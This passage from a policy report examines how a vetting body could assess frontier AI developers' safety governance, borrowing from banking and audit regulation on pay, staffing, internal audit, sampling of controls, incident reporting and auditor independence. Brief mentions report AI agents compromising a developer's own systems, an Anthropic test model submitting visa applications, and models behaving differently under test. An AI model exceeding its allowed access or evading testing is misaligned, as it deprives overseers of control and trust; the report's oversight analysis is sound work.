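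Even under these rules, senior control staff, like other senior staff with large bonuses, normally receive at least half of the bonus in shares or similar instruments, and part of it arrives only after several years. At a large bank, one trading desk may barely affect the share price, so the compliance officer who checks it has little to gain from ignoring a problem there. But a frontier developer may depend on one family of models, so its head of evaluations could affect the share price with a single report.

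A vetting body should therefore be stricter than bank supervisors. Developers could pay evaluators, compliance staff and internal auditors in cash, or in units of a broad investment fund that vest over the same period as their colleagues' stock. The safety committee would approve their pay, and the company would buy back any shares they already owned, using a price set before any pending test. Replacing $1 million of stock a year for each of 200 people would cost $200 million a year in cash. That is 0.025 percent of an $800 billion valuation, though a smaller developer might struggle to find the money.

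### Does equity make staff more careful?

Equity can also encourage caution, because an employee whose shares vest over four years has a reason to worry that a disastrous release could wipe out the company. Experience in banking suggests that this isn't enough. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the financial crisis if their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders', and some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives had kept their shares and lost heavily, so they probably hadn't seen the danger coming.

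Equity also doesn't account for harm to outsiders. Suppose that a delay at the $800 billion developer would cost shareholders $16 billion but remove a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $5 trillion of damage to outsiders. Releasing the model on time exposes shareholders to an expected loss of $8 billion, so the delay costs them more than it saves. The expected loss to shareholders and outsiders together is $58 billion, which makes the delay clearly worthwhile.

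Shareholders in this example would want the delay only if the chance of disaster were above 2 percent. For society as a whole, the delay would be worthwhile above about 0.3 percent, or somewhat more after counting what customers lose by waiting. Making staff hold their shares for longer wouldn't close this gap, because they would still bear only a share of the company's losses. Legal liability for the damage wouldn't close it either, since shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

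## Assessing safety, security and compliance staff

Even safety staff with no financial interest in a launch can't check it properly if they are too few or lack the skills, computing power or authority. Financial regulation sets standards for employees below board level as well. In the US, FINRA examines these employees itself. In Britain, firms certify their own staff every year, under a law the government now plans to repeal.

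### FINRA's examinations

FINRA's *1210. Registration Requirements* requires people who do securities business for a broker-dealer to pass exams and register before they start. Brokers register as representatives, and the managers who supervise them register as principals, which takes a further exam. A firm with more than one person normally needs at least two principals, so it still has a qualified supervisor if one resigns. *1220. Registration Categories* requires the chief compliance officer to qualify too, through either the general exams or a specialist one.

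According to FINRA's *Series 24*, the main exam for principals has 150 questions about a supervisor's job, including 32 on trading and 9 on registration and personnel. A member firm must sponsor each candidate. The pass mark in 2025 was 70 percent, according to an earlier version of *Series 24*.

In 2024, more than 70 percent of candidates for FINRA's three most popular exams, including this one, passed at the first attempt, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026). FINRA is cutting the wait after a first or second failure from 30 days to 15. It can do this because it draws the questions for each sitting of its busiest exams from a pool of thousands, so candidates can't count on seeing the same ones again. A principal who has been out of the industry for two years generally has to pass the exam again, unless they have kept up their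 training.

An exam like this can establish that a supervisor knows the rules. It can't establish that she would report her firm's most profitable trader.

### Why Britain plans to drop yearly certificates

The UK Certification Regime covers staff below the senior managers whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm, not the regulator, checks that each of them is fit and proper and issues a certificate, and it repeats both steps every year. About 139,000 people held certificates in June 2025, according to Mondaq's *FAQs On Proposed Reforms To The UK Senior Managers And Certification Regime*.

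In April 2026 the government decided to remove the regime, including the yearly renewal, from the Financial Services and Markets Act and let regulators set their own lighter rules. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) gives the reasons. Most of the 58 respondents to its consultation wanted the change. Large firms said that thousands of individual assessments took up managers' time, and several respondents called the certificate a formality that added little to what firms already record. A small minority said that the regime makes staff below the top feel personally accountable, and that standards could slip without it, particularly at smaller firms.

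The regulators published their plans on 22 October. The FCA would end certification without replacing it, as National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains. Firms would check a person's honesty and competence on appointment, and again whenever they had a reason to. The PRA would still expect banks and insurers to take reasonable steps to keep people of poor repute out of the jobs that now need a certificate. Firms must keep certifying for now, because the change depends on a bill before Parliament and the regulators don't intend to finish their rules until the second half of 2027.

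Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) puts the expected saving at £133 million a year, or roughly £960 for each certified person. The FCA accepts that the change could add risk. It has asked whether to keep certification for some roles and whether to keep some of the references that firms must now get from past employers, according to Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026).

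Most of the complaints came from firms that pay for the system, and the Treasury's response contains no estimate of how much misconduct the certificates prevented. The complaints are better evidence against repeating checks on a fixed date than against checking people. A frontier developer might have 500 people in sensitive jobs, so even at £960 each the cost would be under £500,000 a year. But the developer would learn more by checking someone when they change jobs, gain access to a more capable model or play a part in an incident than by checking them on a fixed date.

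### Skills, vacancies and authority

There is no recognised qualification for testing frontier models. An assessor can instead take each risk listed in the developer's safety framework and work out what staff must be able to do about it. The figures below are for an invented developer.

| Risk | What staff must be able to do | Posts | Filled | Left in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work | 6 | 3 | 2 |
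| Cyberattacks | Break into well-defended networks themselves | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Loss of control | Spot a model that behaves differently under test | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Theft of the model | Defend a network against a foreign intelligence service | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The developer has filled three-quarters of its posts overall, but half the biology posts are empty, and the security team has lost four people in a year and now has five. The assessor could check the remaining staff's skills by bringing in a virologist and asking the biology team to go through its latest test with her.

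Turnover figures should include people who moved to other teams, because the safety team loses an evaluator whether they resign or managers transfer them to product work. The assessor should also ask those who left why they did, to distinguish a hiring problem, such as people leaving for better pay, from departures after managers overruled staff, which suggest that the developer ignores its safety staff.

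The safety team's evaluators also need computing power and the right models. The system that allocates a developer's computing power normally records each request, so an assessor can check how much the team requested, how much it received and how long it waited. The team should receive the version the company intends to release, with enough time to test it. It should also have a version without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, since a model may refuse a task it is able to do.

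An assessor can best check authority by asking a specific question, such as who could halt a training run at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If the duty engineer must first reach a vice-president, the vice-president holds the authority. The assessor should also ask when somebody last stopped a run for safety reasons and what happened to that person.

### Screening people who can reach the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer should therefore screen people according to what they can access, whatever their job title. In the US, the SEC's Rule 17f-2 similarly requires broker-dealers to fingerprint most of their staff, but exempts employees who don't sell securities and have no access to securities, money or the original records of either.

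The assessor should use the access system to list the accounts that can read the model weights, then compare that list with the list of people the developer has screened. The accounts may include those of contractors and the cloud supplier's employees, as well as those of AI agents, which no background check covers. Agents' access matters because OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's own systems in 2026.

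Screening would normally cover identity, past employers, criminal records, and debts or outside payments that could give someone a hold over the person. But a check at hiring can't identify an engineer whom a foreign state recruits two years later, and refusing people because of their nationality would shut out many good researchers and could break discrimination law.

Cutting access is often more effective than repeating the screening. Suppose 400 people can copy the weights but only 60 have needed to in the past three months. Removing the other 340 people's access would probably protect the model better than screening all 400 again. The developer could also require two people to approve any copy, so that one person couldn't steal the model alone.

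### Can the team do the work?

A team can be skilled and still be too small for the work the company has promised. Suppose the invented developer's policy requires these reviews each month:

| Type of review | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major release | 2 | 400 | 800 |
| Update or new tool | 12 | 60 | 720 |
| New internal use | 6 | 80 | 480 |
| Incident report | 40 | 4 | 160 |
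| **All reviews** | | | **2,160** |

The company pays each evaluator for about 150 hours a month, of which 90 go to reviews and the rest to building new tests, training, meetings and leave. The policy requires 2,160 hours of reviews a month, which takes 24 evaluators. The developer planned for enough staff, with 24 evaluation posts counting those for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only 19 are filled. Those 19 people can supply 1,710 hours, or 79 percent of the requirement, so the backlog grows by 450 hours a month.

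A shortage of biologists reduces the company's capacity further. If a quarter of the work in every review must be done by a biologist, the promised reviews take 540 biologist hours a month, but the company's three biologists can supply only 270. The company can then complete only half of those reviews, even though it has 79 percent of the evaluators it needs.

Working harder wouldn't fix this. The whole team could cover the total if everyone spent 114 hours on reviews and neglected the new tests, but each biologist would need to spend 180 hours, more than the company pays them for. The developer has to hire biologists, release less often or find a faster way to do the reviews.

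Managers can make almost any team look big enough by assuming that reviews are short, so the assessor should estimate the hours needed per review from time records for past reviews. If the developer claims that AI tools have halved the work, the assessor could plant known flaws in a test model and see whether the quicker review still finds them. Monthly totals can also hide weeks when the team has too much work, for example because two major releases fall in the same week.

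### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely do this calculation. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to publish how many safety staff it employs or how much computing power those staff get. Much of the public evidence comes from job advertisements, resignations and press reports.

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the executive who runs its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus shares. It hired someone from Anthropic for the post in February 2026. An assessor would want to know who did the job in the meantime. Also in February, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its small mission alignment team and reassigned its members. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation.

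Other developers lost safety staff too. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who worked on safety at xAI had announced their departures in the weeks before its Grok chatbot produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Reports like these seldom include the number of staff who stayed, so they can't be used to calculate a turnover rate. They also overrepresent people willing to speak publicly.

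In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

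The pledge was also weaker than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023. If that capacity had since grown tenfold, OpenAI could have fully met the pledge with 2 percent of the new total. A vetting body should ask for a share of current capacity, measured every quarter from system logs.

### A licence for safety officers

Thomas suggests that the self-regulatory organisation he proposes could license the safety officers who sign off a developer's evaluations. The licence would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another employer. Safety officers from all the developers would also sit on a joint committee that could report new risks directly to the organisation's board. Thomas compares this to the professional bodies for actuaries and lawyers.

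An officer who refused to sign might lose her job, but she would keep her licence. If she signed something she knew to be false, she could lose the right to do the same job at any developer. The licence would give her a reason to resist her employer that a company training certificate wouldn't.

Thomas doesn't specify what the licence would test. An examiner could give candidates a file of real test records and ask whether they would sign. In the invented case of the discarded runs, the model broke in three times in the first twelve runs and never in the next twenty-eight. If changing the setup had made no difference, all three break-ins would fall in the first twelve runs only about 2 percent of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the team chose when to make the change after seeing results. A good candidate would conclude that the change probably mattered, then ask whether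 it had fixed a fault that let the model in too easily or removed a tool the model needed.

She should also see that twenty-eight failures do not prove the model can't get in, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all twenty-eight attempts about 5 percent of the time.

There is a strong case against a licence that mainly tests methods. An exam written in 2023 would have covered little about agents that work unsupervised for hours. FINRA can protect its busiest exams with huge question banks, but an AI licence might attract only a few hundred candidates, many of whom know one another. The people best able to write the questions would be their colleagues. Licensed officers might also defend the methods they had learned, and developers already short of biologists would have fewer to choose from. FINRA can waive its exams for people with experience in related fields,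 but only in exceptional cases.

Rules that hold managers accountable can also go unused. British regulators have brought no cases under senior managers' statutory duty of responsibility, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*. The fine on TSB's former technology chief was for breaking a separate conduct rule.

These objections count more against the exam than against the power to revoke a licence. A vetting body could begin with a public register of the people who sign evaluations, a short list of their duties, and a hearing for anyone accused of signing a false report. Each officer could work through a new case each year, based on a recent failure at one of the developers. Only the person who signs would need a licence, so the developer could still hire a virologist who had never tested an AI model.

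## Testing internal controls, compliance and internal audit

A control is a step that a company builds into its work to prevent or catch mistakes, such as having a safety officer sign off an evaluation. A developer may promise dozens of controls in its safety framework. Compliance staff check that their colleagues follow them, and internal auditors check whether the controls and the compliance staff's checks work well. An assessor from a vetting body can't repeat all of this, but she can find out whether the compliance staff and auditors are free to report bad news, then test a few controls herself.

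### What bank supervisors require

The Basel Committee covers compliance and internal audit in separate papers. Its compliance paper dates from 2005, and *The internal audit function in banks* (2012) replaced a version from 2001. The table combines both papers with the committee's 2015 governance principles.

| Condition | Compliance | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Usually to senior managers, with a right to go straight to the board | To the board or its audit committee |
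| Departure of the head | The bank tells its supervisor, and gives the reasons | Only the board or audit committee can dismiss the head, and the bank makes the dismissal public |
| Access | Any records and staff that the work requires | All of the bank's records and data |
| Money | Enough to do the job | A budget approved by the audit committee |
| Other duties | Preferably none, though small banks may combine jobs | No part in designing or running controls |

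Compliance staff advise on new products as well as checking them, so they work closely with managers. Internal auditors keep more distance, because an auditor who helped write a developer's release procedure would later be judging her own work. Under guidelines published by the Bank for International Settlements, internal auditors should also form their own view of a bank's risks and discuss it directly with the board.

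Even independent internal auditors usually need a manager to approve their expenses. The Bahrain central bank's rules, which appear in Thomson Reuters' *Independence and Objectivity* (2018), require internal audit to report directly to the audit committee and "administratively" to the chief executive. The administrative reporting line can give the chief executive some leverage over the audit team. At an AI developer, the assessor should ask who approved the team's last hire and whether anyone has refused it money for an outside specialist.

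In the US, the OCC has applied a more detailed set of "heightened standards" to large banks since 2014. As adopted, the standards had the audit committee approve the appointment, dismissal and pay of the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, and did not allow any executive in charge of a business unit to oversee the internal auditors. As of August 2026, the standards in the federal code still set out separate roles for operating units, independent risk management and internal audit.

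In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for those standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would cut the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*. The agency also asked whether banks should have more freedom to divide the roles. A vetting body that wants to borrow a clause should therefore check the current code first.

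American bank supervisors have also narrowed what their examiners can demand. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, an OCC or FDIC examiner can order a bank to fix a practice only if it breaks a law or could materially harm the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* explains that examiners can still point out lesser weaknesses, but the bank doesn't have to correct them or tell its board. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* notes that the rule's definition of harm matches every component of a bank's supervisory rating except management.

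The rule is a reasonable response to complaints about paperwork, but it would work badly for AI. Suppose a developer's staff ignore its release approval procedure, and nothing has gone wrong yet. The developer has lost no money, and most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. An examiner who could consider only financial harm would have little to object to. A vetting body could keep the useful part of the rule by requiring examiners to explain, step by step, how each defect they report could lead to serious harm.

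### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett (2024), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers should adopt internal audit, an ordinary part of corporate governance, before inventing anything new. The argument starts from the board's dependence on executives for information. A chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust what the chief risk officer says about the size of the risks.

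Internal auditors could find weak practices that the people using them have missed or ignored. Developers often have the same people build a model and evaluate it during training, and those people may play down a worrying result without meaning to. Auditors could sit in on their discussions of the results. They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework, because a pause would be so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to decide their safeguards are adequate. In the invented case of the discarded runs, an auditor could have counted the jobs on the computing cluster and found that the report covered only twenty-eight of forty runs.

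An internal audit function would also give the board a second source of information. Schuett mentions OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, but admits it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. He adds that auditors could take reports from whistleblowers. Staff might trust auditors more than they trust managers, and sensitive details would stay inside the company.

Schuett accepts that internal audit can slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods. Repeating the work could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He suggests that such delays can be in a developer's own interest, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. A developer could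 answer that it might lose more by launching after a rival.

Managers can also compromise the auditors' independence through informal pressure, regardless of whom the auditors report to. The benefits also depend on the auditors' expertise, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests hiring some auditors and teaching them about AI, and training some AI governance specialists as auditors.

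He concludes that these limits don't outweigh the benefits. The studies he cites link internal audit to stronger controls, better financial performance and lower perceived risk, but this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors. When he wrote, public information suggested that no frontier developer had an internal audit function, so there was no evidence from AI developers. He also warns that a company might benefit more from being seen to have auditors than from their work.

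### Building the function

Schuett left open how to set up such a team. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) take up that question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, written for an AI governance taskforce at Arcadia Impact in London.

The chief audit executive starts by listing the worst risks, such as a criminal using the model for a large cyberattack. She traces how each could happen and marks every control that should interrupt it. These controls are the candidates for audit. She ranks them by the risk that remains, and the board approves a plan for the year. A sample plan gives 100 working days to the tests for dangerous cyber abilities, 100 to the filters that block harmful answers, and 80 to incident response. This is too much work for one person in a year, but two or three could do it.

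Gomez and colleagues sort the audits into three levels:

| Level | What auditors might check | How soon findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal what the model can really do | Quickly | High |
| Surrounding systems | Whether monitoring catches misuse | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people approved a release, with the right information | Slowest | Low |

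Governance audits alone can give false assurance. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written policies and a risk register but left known weaknesses unfixed.

The ratings are the paper's own judgments, and the one for governance looks optimistic. OpenAI replaced most of its board within days in 2023, and Gomez and colleagues themselves note that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Auditors should review governance again after either kind of change, even if they examined the board a month earlier.

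A developer can staff internal audit with employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the company and can see secret material without it leaving the premises, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start sooner, but it needs access to the company's secrets and may want to sell the company other services. The British online bank Monzo outsourced the work in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

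Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists when needed. Their example is METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, which reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on interviews, written responses and a checklist that Anthropic filled in, then identified where the evidence was strong or limited. This protected sensitive material but left METR dependent on the accuracy of Anthropic's answers.

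Auditors' access determines how much they can establish. They can judge from organisation charts and written procedures whether a control ought to work, but they need interviews and incident records to learn whether people follow it, and logs or the model itself to check anything technical. A developer can reduce the risk of leaks by having auditors work in a sealed environment that allows no copying, or by restricting how long they have access and how many queries they can make. OpenAI restricted both time and queries when it let Apollo Research, an outside testing group, inspect the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

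Auditors who see too little evidence should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker opinion than the usual "reasonable assurance". An assessor should check the level of assurance in an internal audit report before reading its conclusion.

Most industries audit their highest-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model came out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between one yearly audit and the next. They suggest updating the audit plan during the year and auditing an area more often after an incident. Automated checks could run continuously. For a sudden problem, auditors could complete a narrower review in six to eight weeks, which is quick for an audit but too slow to inform a decision due within days.

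Internal auditors report their findings to managers and the board, giving each a severity rating, a named owner and a deadline. The assessor should read the previous year's findings and count how many are overdue. For each closed finding, she should check who closed it and whether the auditors tested the fix, since a manager may have marked the problem as fixed without that test.

### Design and operation of one control

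Suppose a developer's framework says the company won't release a model until the evaluation team signs off. An auditor first considers whether the rule would work if everyone followed it. "Release" might not cover updates, or models that only the company's own staff use. Any junior member might be able to sign for the team. The signature might mean only that the team has seen the results, not that it approves. The rule would also do very little if the chief executive could overrule the team without telling anyone.

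A better version would name the head of evaluations and one deputy. The release system would block any model version that neither had approved, and the approval record would list every test run, including discarded ones. The chief executive could overrule them only in writing, with a copy to the safety committee the same day.

To check whether people follow the rule, the auditor needs a complete list of releases. She should take it from the system that makes models available to users, because the evaluation team's list would leave out any release that bypassed the team. The five releases below are invented.

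| Release | Approved | Released | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 March | 6 March | The head of evaluations approved this version | Pass |
| B | 19 March | 18 March | The approval came a day late | Fail |
| C | 2 April | 9 April | Engineers trained the model further on 5 April | Fail |
| D | 20 April | 21 April | A product manager signed while the head was away | Fail |
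| E | None | 30 April | The evaluation team never heard about it | Fail |

The team's own list would contain releases A to D, all signed. Someone who checked only for signatures would report that the control had worked every time, when it had worked for only one of the five releases.

Release C is the hardest to detect. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. They also suggest looking for releases that the framework stopped or changed, and for launches that went ahead despite an unresolved objection.

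The auditor should also look at the time stamps. If the head of evaluations approved a 90-page report four minutes after receiving it, her approval was not much of a check.

### How many items to check

A developer might release forty models and updates in a year, and an auditor can check the release controls for all of them. Other controls, such as revoking an employee's access to a model's weights after a job change, operate thousands of times, so the auditor has to test a sample.

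If a control fails with probability *p*, the chance that an auditor finds no failures in *n* randomly chosen items is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a control that fails 5 percent of the time and a sample of 25, this is 0.95<sup>25</sup>, or about 28 percent.

To do better, she can find the smallest *n* that brings 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> below 5 percent, which is 59. Testing 58 items leaves a chance of 5.1 percent, and testing 59 leaves 4.8 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates.

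| Control fails | Chance that 25 items show no failure | Clean items needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the time | 78 percent | 299 |
| 5 percent | 28 percent | 59 |
| 10 percent | 7 percent | 29 |
| 20 percent | 0.4 percent | 14 |

A control that fails 5 percent of the time or more would rarely produce a clean sample of 59, but a clean sample doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the control works. If the sample contains one failure, the auditor needs 93 items with no second failure to draw the same conclusion. She should choose the sample size before she starts, instead of adding items until the result looks acceptable.

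Random samples can also miss failures that cluster. Suppose staff approve 200 changes in a year, including 20 in the week before a big launch, and ten of those 20 approvals are defective. A random sample of 25 from the full year would miss all ten defects about a quarter of the time. An auditor who checked the 20 approvals from launch week would find all ten with less work. It is usually best to check everything from the riskiest period and a random sample of the rest.

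Even a low failure rate may be too high. A bank can tolerate a few badly filed loan documents because each loan is small. If an AI developer skips the safety review for one release in forty, its compliance rate is 97.5 percent, but the unreviewed release could be its most capable model.

### What incidents reveal about internal reporting

Incidents test a company's reporting when nobody is expecting a test. The assessor can leave the technical cause to security specialists and ask for a dated list of who knew what. This one is invented:

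| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| An engineer sees something odd | 3 March |
| Somebody recognises the danger | 21 March |
| The work stops | 25 March |
| The safety committee hears | 9 April |
| The affected outside company hears | 12 April |
| The government hears | 20 April |

The company could truthfully say that it stopped the work within four days of recognising the danger, but it did so 22 days after the first sign. The assessor should record both figures because they reflect two different problems, in this case that the engineers were slow to understand what they had seen and that the managers took too long to tell the board.

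Engineers were also slow to understand what they saw in OpenAI's 2026 incident. They noticed unauthorised traffic in May but recognised its significance only in July. Until then, nobody knew there was anything serious to tell the board, so a rule requiring OpenAI to inform directors within a day would have made little difference. A rule that a second team must review any unexplained activity by an AI agent might have helped more, though it would produce many false alarms. An assessor can test whether such a rule works by asking an outside engineer which alerts, from a sample that staff have closed, she would have kept open.

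She should also establish who could have halted the work at each date, and whether that person knew enough to do it. An engineer might be able to stop one suspicious run, while only a senior executive can stop all similar runs.

California and New York have legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents, whereas federal officials set none after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. These laws cover only the incidents they define, and a developer may spend days deciding whether it has "discovered" one. Its procedure should therefore specify who makes that decision and by when.

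At Google, the timeline needs an extra row for the date the news passed from DeepMind's managers to Alphabet's directors. At Meta, the chairman is also the chief executive, so telling the chairman does not inform any independent director. The assessor should record when the first independent director heard.

### Testing a whistleblowing channel

Staff need another way to reach the board if their own managers are part of the problem. California requires large developers to run an anonymous channel, and EU law generally gives companies seven days to acknowledge a whistleblower's report and three months to respond to it. An assessor can use the case files to check whether a company met such deadlines, but the files won't show concerns that people were unwilling to report.

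If the safety committee's chair agrees, the assessor can send a test report. It should be plausible and accuse no real person. For example, it could be written as if by an evaluator who claims that a summary for the board left out some test runs. The assessor then sees how long an answer takes, who reads the report, and whether it reaches the directors unedited.

The assessor should also find out whether anyone at the developer tries to identify the sender of an anonymous report. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to discover who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone the bank had hired. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million. A developer's security staff can probably trace a message sent from a company laptop, so the assessor should ask who can order such a search and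 look at the log of past ones.

An assessor can learn little about a reporting channel from the number of reports alone. If 500 safety and research staff made only two reports in a year, the others may have had no concerns, or they may not have trusted the channel. An anonymous survey can help the assessor tell which. If 40 people say they had a serious safety concern but only two used the channel, the assessor should find out what the other 38 did. Many may have resolved it with a colleague, which is often the best outcome, but if they kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, the channel isn't working.

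Retaliation can take a long time to appear. A year after each report, a reviewer from outside the company could compare the pay, duties and access of the person who made it with those of similar colleagues. There will be too few cases for statistical analysis, so the reviewer would have to read each one. The check works only for people who gave their names.

Schuett's idea of sending reports to internal audit suits most complaints, but staff need a different recipient for complaints about the auditors, such as the chair of the safety committee. British banks must appoint a non-executive director to oversee their whistleblowing arrangements, and an AI developer could do the same. Employees should still be free to go to the government, because an internal channel that keeps dangerous technical details inside the company can also help it conceal a scandal.

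### Ellul and Yerramilli's index

Some evidence from banks links powerful control staff to lower risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) used public filings for 1995 to 2010 to build an index of risk managers' standing at about 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks).

Most of the index concerns the chief risk officer. A company scored higher if it had one, if that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if their pay was high compared with the chief executive's. The rest of the index concerns the board's risk committee, with higher scores for frequent meetings and independent members with experience in finance. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the measures with principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives the most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together.

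Companies with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a company's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next. These results are more encouraging than those of Erkens and colleagues, who found that firms with more independent boards did worse in the crisis. But the two studies used different samples, so they don't prove that a strong chief risk officer matters more than independent directors.

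It is hard to tell what caused what. A cautious chief executive may both lend carefully and pay a chief risk officer well, in which case the company would have been safer even with a weak risk officer. Measuring the index a year before the losses helps rule out that the losses changed the index, but a cautious culture could have shaped both. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of differences between companies that never change, but not the effect of a new chief executive who strengthens the risk staff and cuts back on risky loans in the same year.

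The index also offers no direct evidence about compliance or internal audit, because it measures risk management. AI developers could easily manipulate it if a vetting body used it to score them. For example, a company could quickly make its chief risk officer one of its five highest earners without giving her the power to delay a release.

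## Checking the external auditor's independence

A developer usually chooses and pays its external auditor, so an auditor who reports a serious problem may lose the client. American law has tried to limit this conflict of interest in financial audits since the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work.

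### Rules for financial auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the audit committee of a listed company's board responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, so managers no longer choose who checks their figures. The auditor is barred from keeping the client's books, designing its financial computer systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit or doing its managers' jobs, because it would have to check its own work. It can do some other work, such as tax advice, if the audit committee approves in advance.

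The lead audit partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over to colleagues after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. The people on the audit and their close families can't own the client's shares, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the SEC supervises, inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors review the working papers of selected past audits. In about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, they found that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The inspectors also need protection from the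 firms they inspect. KPMG hired people from the board and used leaked lists of the audits the board was about to inspect, and it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

These rules cover the auditor of a listed developer's accounts but not of its safety controls. Most could easily be extended to safety auditors. The safety committee could choose the auditor, who could be barred from also writing the developer's safety framework, building its monitoring software or running its pre-release tests. Inspecting safety audits would be the hardest part to replicate, because some organization would have to employ people able to redo them.

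### Ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit rating agencies worked under much weaker rules before 2008. A bank that packaged mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view, and it often paid the full fee only to the agency whose rating it used. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received that rating that year.

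The fees weren't the only cause, since the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. An earlier change in who paid the agencies gives better evidence about the fees. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did in the years between. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

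Competition among auditors may not protect their independence. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the two older agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting default. Supporters of independent verification for AI, such as the organisation Fathom, want a competitive marketplace of verifiers. This could produce better methods, but it would also let developers choose the most lenient verifier.

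### What Illinois and California have adopted

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California followed in September with two laws that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The table compares these laws with the two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill.

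| | Who may audit | What independence means | What they examine | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Any competent third party with experience of engaging frontier safety experts | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; the fee can't depend on the result | Compliance with the duty to have and follow a safety framework, including internal controls | The public and state officials, both with redactions |
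| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Registered auditors | No relationship likely to impair judgment; no checking one's own work | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Organisations that apply and that the state designates | No dependence on the client or control by it; the fee can't depend on the result | Risks from an AI system or model | No duty to publish or file a report on a client |
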